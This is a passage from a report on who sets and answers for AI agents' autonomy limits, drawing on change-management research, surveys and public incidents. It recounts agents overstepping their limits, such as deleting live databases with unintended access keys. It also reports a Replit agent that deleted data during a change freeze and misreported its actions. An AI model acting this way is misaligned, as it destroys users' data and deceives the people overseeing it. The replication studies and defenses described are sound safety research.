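The FCA's findings on governance in general were more favorable, as firms whose arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, similarly reports that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, but that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures.

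DORA recommends that when teams approve their own work, a colleague on the team review each change, automated tests catch errors, and high-risk changes get extra scrutiny. The 2019 report adds automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. Boards would still make decisions that trade speed against business risk.

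Setting an autonomy threshold is that kind of decision. DORA's results are therefore strong evidence against having a distant committee approve an agent's individual refunds, but much weaker evidence against letting the fraud desk or a risk committee set the refund cap.

### When AI writes the changes

AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes that teams produce. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% used AI at work. People who relied on it more reported faster delivery, but also more failed releases and unplanned repairs. A year earlier, heavier use was associated with both slower delivery and more of these problems, so teams had apparently learned to work faster with AI but not to control the errors.

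Some developers argue that instability matters less when AI also speeds up repairs. DORA looked for evidence that heavier AI use weakened the link between instability and harms such as burnout and worse products, and found none.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI-generated code. It also argues that testing and change approval have to expand with the volume of code, or finished work will pile up waiting for manual security reviews. The report offers a framework for estimating returns and does not test a new approval process. The 2025 estimates concern the use of AI rather than who approves its output, so neither report confirms or overturns the 2019 result.

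More recent data suggest that the pile-up is real. CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, analyzed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that failures had become less common since the start of the year and teams were fixing them sooner. Yet most teams were not delivering faster, because reviewing and integrating changes had not become as easy as starting them.

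AI thus strengthens the argument for checks, because more changes fail, but it also strengthens the argument against requiring outside approval for each change, because there are far more of them. The same is true of an agent that issues refunds. If the number of refunds grows tenfold and the number of supervisors stays the same, each supervisor will have a tenth of the time for each refund.

### Why outside authority helped in some places

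Mine committees and bank risk functions were associated with fewer serious losses, but change boards were not. The three groups differ in how much the people with authority know about the work, how quickly they can act, and whether they can refuse in practice.

| Who has authority | Knowledge of the work | Speed | Power to refuse | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union safety committee in a mine | High, since members work there | Can act on site | Can shut a section under the union's contract | Fewer deaths and traumatic injuries, mainly in large mines |
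| Strong risk function in a bank | Full-time staff who study the bank's risks | Works alongside the business | Backed by rank, pay and access to the board | Lower tail risk and higher returns |
| Change advisory board | Often far from the change | Teams wait for a decision | Formal, but some boards never use it | Slower delivery, no fewer failed changes |

The defaults also differ. A mine keeps running unless the committee stops it, so the committee causes delay only when it sees a danger, whereas every software change, safe or dangerous, waits until the board approves it. For the login agent, supervisor approval of 10,000 resets at $4 each would cost $40,000. If the fraud desk instead set the limits, audited 500 resets at the same price and could suspend the agent at any time, the reviews would cost $2,000, but the audit would come too late to prevent some thefts.

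No study has varied knowledge, speed and the power to refuse separately, and other differences between these settings could explain the results. The most obvious difference is whether the harm can be undone. Software teams can often reverse a bad release within minutes, so an outside approver has little to prevent, but nobody can undo a roof fall. AI agents take actions of both kinds. The retailer can correct a badly worded product description as soon as somebody notices it, but it will rarely recover a payment to a thief.

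## What AI-agent incidents show about who chose the autonomy and who paid

The best-documented failures of AI agents come from software development, where companies let agents write programs, run commands and change live systems. After such a failure, the company usually explains what broke, but seldom who chose the agent's limits or whether that person stood to lose anything if the agent failed.

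| Incident | Who let the AI act | Who bore the cost | Cause that the company or user gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user forbade changes, but the agent could reach the live database | The user's company | A database that testing shared with the live site |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Engineers, one with more access than Amazon expected | Cloud customers in one Chinese region | A misconfigured role |
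| Amazon's online store, March 2026 (one of several outages) | An engineer who followed an AI tool's advice | Shoppers and the store, to an unknown extent | An outdated wiki, and systems that let the error spread |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | The site's owner | The site's owner | His own over-reliance on the agent |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The founder, who hadn't provided for the powerful access key it found | The founder, car rental companies and their customers | Missing safeguards at the company that stored the data |

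### An interruption at Amazon's cloud division

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in part of China. AWS engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes their account and Amazon's reply.

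In a public response, Amazon acknowledged the interruption but attributed it to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that granted too much access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer's excessive permissions were "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. But access rights are one way an organization sets an autonomy threshold.

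According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. So it seems nobody chose a limit specifically for Kiro. The agent inherited a limit set for a person, which in this case was too loose even for the person.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment manually. Companies require a second approval because people make mistakes like that, but that requirement didn't apply here. In its response, Amazon doesn't identify who configured the role or who decided that one person's approval was enough.

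"User error" also puts the blame on the engineer. This can create a *moral crumple zone*, where a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term fits only partly here, since the engineer could have made Kiro ask before each step. But an engineer probably has little influence over how the company assigns permissions to agents or how strongly it encourages their use. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

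AWS afterwards trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so a second engineer now shares the decision. Unlike many change advisory boards, that engineer knows the work, but may be under the same pressure to finish quickly.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the two sides agree that it happened but disagree about where.

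### Pressure to use the tools

Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of its AI agent, Kiro, among its developers and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also sells subscriptions to Kiro, so wide use among its own developers would give it a success story for customers.

A developer could meet the weekly use target and still approve every command, so the target did not require anyone to loosen a threshold. But if a company measures use and not checking, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that developers will shift effort from checking to use. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people relied on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one engineer's impression, so it can't establish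 how common the behavior is.

Some of the pressure to use AI tools led to waste rather than risk. An internal Amazon leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked employees by how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they used. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that some employees ran trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told employees that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

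These accounts appeared in May 2026, two months after the outages in Amazon's store, so the outages had evidently not ended the pressure. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29 and described it as an informal tracker that a group of employees had created. According to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*, the company now counts AI-assisted code that ships. That measure is harder to inflate than tokens, but it still credits output without deducting for repairs.

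Senior engineers often do the repairs. In a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. A London engineer at another company told Nolan that cheaper staff had used AI to build poor software that far better-paid colleagues then had to fix. The junior developer's time saving is visible immediately, before a colleague has to spend time on the repair.

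### Outages in Amazon's online store

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says that during the longest reported incident, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's infrastructure, reviewed the failures at a weekly operations meeting.

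A briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the Financial Times report. Someone deleted a reference to AI from an internal document before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

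Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error affect more than it should have, and updated its guidance. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first report.

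If Amazon's account is right, the AI tool gave advice and a person acted on it, which is the second-lowest level of autonomy in Zheng and colleagues' scheme. Leaving every action to a person did not prevent the failure, because the person trusted the advice. A limit on how much of the store a single change could affect would have reduced the damage, whether a person or an agent made the change.

Reports conflict on who had to approve changes afterwards. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. In a public response, Amazon also said that claims it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

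Other reports describe rules that cover more than AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary measures for about 335 critical systems, including those for orders and payments. NDTV, relying on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported that engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. Treadwell called the aim "controlled friction".

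The 90-day reset and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, since a rule for every change to a critical system doesn't need to mention AI. Treadwell may also have proposed a special rule for AI-assisted changes that the company never adopted. Some later commentary treats the question as settled, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which presents the additional senior reviews as fact.

If the reports of the reset are correct, individual engineers lost some of their freedom to change critical systems, and reviewers and an executive gained authority. Treadwell is responsible for the store's availability and presumably wants his engineers to work quickly, so his incentives are probably more balanced than those of someone whose only job is to increase AI use. In May, he told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

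This is the closest Amazon came to shifting authority to someone who bore the risk, and it happened only after shoppers had lost service. The reports don't compare failure rates before and after the reset, so they can't show whether the change worked.

### When the person who gives permission also pays

At Amazon, leaders set the adoption target, engineers gave the agent permission to act and customers lost the service. In several smaller cases, the same person decided to use the agent, gave it permission and suffered the loss.

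Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website for DataTalks.Club, which offers data courses. A setup mistake on his new laptop made the live site look like a set of duplicates that was safe to delete, and the agent erased it along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

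PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident in April 2026. Its founder and chief executive, Jeremy Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access key from an unrelated file. This erased the company's live database and its backup in nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) draws on Crane's posts and an interview with him.

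Crane sponsored the agent and stood to gain from the time it saved. He was also harmed by its failure, and was still working to restore service 30 hours after the deletion. But the rental companies lost reservations and new customer sign-ups, and there is no sign in the account that they had a say in how PocketOS used its agent. Crane's own losses were therefore only part of the harm, although the fear of losing the rental companies as customers gave him some reason to consider their losses too.

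Crane does not seem to have been careless about the risk to himself. He had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and he considered his setup "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". He pointed out that Railway, which stored the data, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and had not restricted the key to one environment.

If Railway could have added a confirmation step at almost no cost, it was the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, although PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. Crane could also have reduced the loss by keeping a backup where the same command couldn't delete it. Because he had to answer to his customers, he had a reason to emphasize other companies' mistakes.

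In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The user had tried to set the agent's autonomy threshold at zero by telling it many times not to change anything without permission. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted SaaStr's live database and then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

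The user had formal authority over the threshold, but the agent's access to the live database determined what it could do. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by rebuilding the situation offline in two versions. In one, a program's tests used the live database, so running them to check a bug fix wiped its records. In the other, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 sessions where they used the temporary one.

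Like the Deepwater Horizon's crew, Grigorev, Crane and the Replit user had much to lose from a failure but underestimated the danger. Grigorev and Crane misjudged what their agents could reach, and the Replit user relied on an instruction that the software did not enforce. Making a risk-bearer responsible for the threshold would therefore not have been enough to prevent these failures.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI research evaluation breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's on-call staff had seen an alert in June and decided not to stop the evaluation. The people who could have stopped it worked for the company that wanted its results, and Hugging Face, which was harmed, had no say.

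### What collections of incidents count

Well-known cases may be unusual, so several groups of researchers have collected incidents and sorted them by cause. For the ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues found 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 incidents that they could verify and in principle reproduce, and in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of these as attacks on products, and 72 had harmed someone in ordinary use. The rest came mainly from vendors' own evaluations.

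Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 involved no attacker. The most common cause was a wrong target (23 incidents), meaning the agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. The second most common was unchecked authority (21), meaning the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required.

Unchecked authority is almost by definition a missing threshold or one that is too loose. Many wrong-target cases also depend on access, since an agent can't delete a live database it can't reach. A tighter threshold might have prevented many of the 44 incidents in these two groups, but the collection doesn't show whether a different decision-maker would have set one.

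Most of these losses arose without an attacker, from ordinary hazards such as a long inbox or a database that testing shared with a live site. This makes security staff a less obvious choice to set thresholds, because the person who looks after that database may know the hazard better than a security specialist does. However, 88 of the 89 demonstrated attacks involved an adversary, so security staff still have to prepare for attacks, even though they have so far caused few of the recorded losses.

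Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents in 108 replications. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The models caused no harm in replications where the researchers added user confirmation as a defense. But the simulated user was a program that approved only what the task called for, and a supervisor with 300 refunds to review won't be that reliable.

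A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, placed after each tool output, also reduced harm for all five models. Harm fell to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment found that warnings had a similar effect on people. To write such a warning, a company needs someone who knows the hazard, and that may be the person who repaired the damage last time.

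*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, and 92 were safety failures without an attacker. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

Among events in the registry in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, compared with 8% of those involving systems that needed human approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this difference as an effect of autonomy. Of the 25 events in the approval group, 23 were vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers had disclosed, which rarely hurt anyone, and the other two both caused harm.

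The registry can't give failure rates either, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. It contains even less about thresholds. All 487 records lack information about which tools the agent could use, and too few sources describe the agent's authority or whether anyone could reverse its actions. For 390 records, the sources also don't establish how well any safeguards worked.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides governance into four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and the engineering operations that release and monitor agents. Of 62 documented failures, 51 (82%) involved more than one layer. Problems with the single agent were the main cause of 52 failures, but 69% of the 62 involved human supervision in some way.

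So a better model or a single safeguard probably would not have been enough. However, AI models did the initial classification of the incidents, and one of the researchers who proposed the four layers settled the disagreements. After a check with a second model, the researchers added 13 incidents they had first excluded, and later removed one of them. Their classification rule also favors the single-agent layer, because it assigns each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it.

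The researchers coded failures by layer, not by who was in charge. A failure coded as "human supervision" could mean that a tired clerk approved too much, that a sponsor had removed the approval step, or that nobody had created one. Each would need a different remedy.

### Failures without an owner

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that teams which rely heavily on agents often have no named owner for the agreed behavior of tools, the chain of actions an agent takes, or the point at which one team's AI output enters another team's system. Software companies usually make the team that builds a component responsible for its failures. But when an agent causes harm, the responsible person could be whoever wrote its instructions, supplied the tool it used or approved its work.

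Iyer matches six of these types of failure to public incidents to show that they are real. The Replit incident is the example of an agent acting outside its scope. Iyer illustrates disputed ownership with a 2024 ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had invented a refund policy that a customer relied on. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

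Another example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated debt-recovery system that treated estimates of people's average income as their actual income. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt did not involve an AI agent, but an agent's estimate could be treated as fact in the same way. The retailer's refund agent might flag a customer as a suspected fraudster, and the accounts department might treat that as a confirmed finding. The customer would bear the loss, and each team could reasonably think the other was responsible for checking.

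Iyer then scores how well different kinds of teams could detect, contain and escalate a set of imagined failures. Teams that rely on agents do worst, mainly where one team's output enters another's system. But Iyer assumes that such teams have no owner for these areas, and shows that the main finding disappears without that assumption. One incident for each type of failure is enough to show that the type exists, but not how often missing ownership causes it.

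### Why the record rarely identifies the decider

The labels researchers give to incidents tend to leave out who set the threshold. When a report gives several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. An agent that deletes the wrong database therefore counts as a "wrong target", even if a manager had earlier insisted on giving it full access. This makes sense for testing models, but it omits the decision to grant that access, which matters most for governance.

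The people who write the first accounts also have a stake in them. Amazon sells the coding agents whose role it disputes, and the employees who spoke anonymously may have opposed using them. News reports can exaggerate too. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually a number, date or model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

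Some databases add errors by using AI to summarize the news. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor, states as fact that the March outages hit AWS, which Amazon denies. Another entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists real estate among the industries involved, although PocketOS serves car rental companies, so anyone counting incidents by industry would misclassify this one.

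All of these collections also depend on someone making an incident public. A deleted database is hard to hide, especially when customers notice. A refund agent that wrongly refuses one customer in 50 may never appear in one, because each customer sees only one refusal and the retailer saves money. Public records therefore probably underrepresent failures that harm customers but not the company.

Companies could record more of this themselves with little effort. Suppose the refund agent pays a thief $300. A useful postmortem (a written review of an incident and its causes) would note that finance approved a $100 cap in March, a team leader raised it to $300 in May to clear a queue, and the returns team's budget covered the loss.

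## What surveys, interviews and usage records show about who decides now

Few companies publish postmortems that detailed, and a postmortem covers only the weeks when something broke. To learn who controls AI systems in ordinary weeks, researchers have mostly surveyed executives or interviewed staff. A few software companies can also count their users' actions.

### Who executives say is accountable

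Two-thirds of senior technology executives say they are accountable for outcomes in systems they don't fully control, according to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026). IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 of these executives in 33 countries and regions from January to April 2026. More than two-thirds said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI, and 80% reported "transformation mandates" directly from the chief executive.

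Together, these answers describe a risk owner who is accountable but has only part of the authority. They need some discounting, though, because most senior managers are responsible for things they don't fully control, and few would tell a pollster that they had too much power. A transformation mandate may also have little to do with AI, and it isn't an instruction to loosen an agent's limits.

The same executives reported an average of 54 AI-agent incidents in the past year, 17% of which took more than four hours to contain. Across 2,000 organizations, that would be about 108,000 incidents. Kumar and colleagues' public registry lists 487 events over almost five years. Respondents may have counted trivial errors, but even 1% of their total would be more than twice the number in the registry.

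IBM also describes how organizations with strong controls divide the work. Risk and compliance teams define "policy thresholds", while business teams answer for the results of each use. Organizations with strong controls run 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance, and have 18% higher operating margins. But these figures don't test the division of work that IBM recommends, because its maturity score counts features such as an owner, an override and a way to roll back changes, not whether risk staff or a business unit sets the limits.

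Nearly three-quarters of the chief executives in BCG's 2026 AI Radar survey said they were their organization's main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The consultancy surveyed nearly 2,400 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives.

In principle a chief executive is well placed to decide, because the company's accounts include both the savings and the losses. But half of the chief executives surveyed believed their job was at risk if AI didn't pay off. Savings can protect that job this year, while a rare failure may come after the chief executive has left, so their personal stakes may be closer to a sponsor's. They were also more confident than others that AI would pay off (62%, against 48% of non-technical executives below the top level). BCG suggests that people close to a decision tend to like it more, or that chief executives have a blind spot about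 the work involved.

The main decision-maker on AI doesn't necessarily choose an agent's refund cap. A chief executive who sets a savings target leaves the cap to someone more junior, who chooses it with that target in mind.

Surveys that ask about accountability get scattered answers. ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level* describes an older Gartner survey, probably from 2024, of more than 1,800 executives. In that survey, 25% said the chief information officer was "primarily accountable" for AI, 16% named an AI leader and 12% named the head of a business unit. Another 12% were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. BCG's later figures may mean the decision has since moved upward, but BCG asked chief executives about themselves, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

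Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 directors and executives in February and March 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Of the directors, 90% said that the C-suite (a company's most senior executives) and the people who report to them were responsible for leading AI. Among the executives, 32% named the C-suite as a group, 22% the level just below it, 27% individual business leaders and 17% the heads of functions such as finance or legal.

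The disagreement is smaller than the headline suggests, because the directors' answer covers both the C-suite and the level below, which 54% of executives also named, and many heads of finance or legal belong to the C-suite. The percentages also come from small subgroups of an already small sample. For autonomy thresholds, the most interesting group is the 27% who named business leaders, since business leaders often sponsor agents.

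Directors were also more likely than executives to rank clear ownership and decision rights among the top three conditions for AI readiness: 45% of directors did, compared with 22% of C-suite executives. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer thinks executives worry less about this because so many of them have some part in AI. The same arrangement can look to a director as if nobody is in charge.

The people who audit and secure these systems are also unsure. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 specialists in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found a similarly wide range of candidates,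 including vendors, across several studies.

In ISACA's survey, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a veto.

| Survey | What it asked about | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Accountability for systems the executive doesn't fully control | AI and governance software, consulting |
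| Gartner | Who is "primarily accountable" for AI initiatives and delivery | Research and advice for executives |
| BCG | Who is the main decision-maker on AI | Consulting on AI strategy |
| Pearl Meyer | Who leads AI and is accountable for AI strategy | Advice on executive pay and leadership |
| ISACA | Who would be ultimately responsible for harm | Training and certification in IT audit and security |

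Each sponsor earns money from the confusion its survey reveals, so there is reason to be careful with the more dramatic numbers. The larger problem is that these questions are about AI in general, so a company could answer all five clearly and still not know who raised the refund agent's cap in May.

### Workers who answer for the system's decisions

Interviews give more detail about particular decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for *From Tool to Agent*, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each had regularly used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated how they used the system.

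The researchers separated *authority* (who issues the decision that matters) from *accountability* (who has to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences). They found three combinations and named each after the role the AI system plays.

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags a possible anomaly on a scan | The doctor | The doctor |
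| Arbiter | An underwriting system approves or denies a loan | The system | The banker who tells the customer |
| Manager | A system assigns shifts or recommends a candidate | The system by default | Workers, who must comply or justify departing from it |

Lee and colleagues call the gap between the last two columns *accountability-authority asymmetry*. It was most visible among the bank workers, whose systems acted as arbiters. One said of a denied loan, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could not explain why, only apologize. Two branch managers said the system gave them little opportunity to record an exception for bankruptcies that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster.

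A returns clerk would be in the same position when the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer. The clerk takes the angry call but may be unable to reverse the refusal. A cap on payments doesn't cover wrongful refusals.

Managers can keep the formal right to overrule AI but lose most of their practical ability to do so. A recruiting director said that the AI recommendation had become the starting point and "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and a supervisor can approve a larger one with one click but has to write a reason for rejecting it. The supervisor will usually accept the agent's proposal. The same $100 cap would be much stricter in practice at a company where approving and rejecting take equal effort.

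Workers also gradually stopped following the system's instructions. A crew member at one restaurant or retail chain said staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred.

Each role appeared mainly in one sector, so the sector may explain some of the differences between roles. The systems included older kinds of software, such as rule-based underwriting, as well as agents built on language models. The researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems, so they can't establish who chose the arrangements. But Lee and colleagues observe that organizations often introduced the systems for productivity or coordination, and that the worker's role emerged afterward. Nobody seems to have decided that the banker should answer for the underwriting system, just as nobody at Amazon seems to have chosen a limit specifically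 for Kiro.

Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found something similar in several years of field research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, described in *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). Employers expected staff to justify and defend AI decisions that the staff hadn't made and often didn't fully understand. Employees rarely passed on an AI output unchanged to customers or colleagues.

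That reworking gives employees some influence, but their influence depends on what they can learn. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), an essay that summarizes the study, the duty to explain decisions tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer for employees who couldn't keep learning from the people they explained decisions to. Reworking may also hide errors from the person who set the agent's limits, for example if a clerk makes up for a wrong refusal with a voucher and doesn't report it.

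### One accountable name

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" in 2019 after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The term describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The bank workers risked taking that blame every time they explained a denial.

Management advice on agents nevertheless often recommends naming one accountable person. There is a good argument for this, because people may otherwise start to hold the software responsible. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed AI as an "employee". They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.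 MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* likewise cites growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for decisions.

Emma Wiles, who worked on this research, says in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that a person should own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. The experiment supports her concern more than her advice, because it tested the effect of a label and didn't compare agents that had a named owner with agents that didn't. The laboratory experiments on accountability also gave mixed results.

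In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG put a similar question to a panel of 29 experts, asking whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, which works out to 21, five and three people.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who sided with the majority, warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility, and described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance has to fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not let AI make high-stakes decisions autonomously but thought it might be fine for other decisions.

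The panel therefore disagreed about how to regard agents, but not about whether to name a person. The recommendations that accompanied the results raise the second issue. One is to name an accountable human for every decision. Another is to "Govern the system, not the agent", which also makes the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who defined its use responsible. SmarterArticles sees a tension here, because a company can name someone far more easily than it can share responsibility among all these parties.

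Whether naming someone helps depends on what that person can change. Suppose the retailer names the supervisor who approves large refunds. The supervisor can reject a single refund but can't lower the cap, change the agent's instructions or shorten a queue of 300 cases a day. When a thief gets $400 through that queue, the company can blame the supervisor, but the agent stays the same. If the company instead names an executive who can suspend the agent, sees what the failures cost and pays for them from the budget that receives the savings, that person can prevent the next loss.

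By that test, many of the technology chiefs in IBM's survey aren't suitable owners either, though executives can usually defend themselves better than clerks can. The number of agents makes the problem worse. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that companies expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. If 50 managers shared them, each would answer for about 33. A report by Accenture and Wharton made a similar point, which Lichtenberg (2026) used as the headline *"Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not"*. Respondents to an earlier survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG (2025) expected AI to gain more decision-making authority within three years, so each agent may also do more.

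### Approval on paper and in practice

Many companies don't require approval before an AI system acts. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterward, 11% said people step in only when something alerts them, and 20% didn't know how their organization oversees AI decisions. Stuff (2026), a South African technology publication, describes people getting involved late, once a price looks wrong or a customer complains.

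These answers reflect what respondents believe about their workplaces, which may differ from what happens there. The 20% who didn't know still matter because they work in fields such as audit and security. If even they can't describe the oversight, their company may never have chosen a threshold, in which case the vendor's default applies. A default can be strict, as Kiro's is, but a vendor that earns more when customers use its agent more has a reason to prefer a loose one.

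In Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code, experienced users skipped approvals about twice as often as new ones. Users made this choice themselves by turning on a setting the vendor had built, and no company had to rewrite a policy first. Some of the difference may only reflect who stayed, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it.

The data can't measure whether people still read the actions they approve. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, described in June 2026 how that attention declines (The Next Web, 2026). He compared approvers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on the first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until someone misses a real emergency. He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing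 a poor job."

That is one engineer's judgment, without measurements, and his employer sells agents that are worth more to customers if they need fewer approvals. It does agree with the experiments on automation bias. In the case of the refund agent, suppose an alert supervisor catches 90% of wrong refunds and a tired one catches 30%. If 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewing a $400 refund prevents an average loss of $7.20 when the supervisor is alert and $2.40 when the supervisor is tired. Each review costs $4, so the tired supervisor's review costs more than it saves. The log lists a person's name beside every payment in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference.

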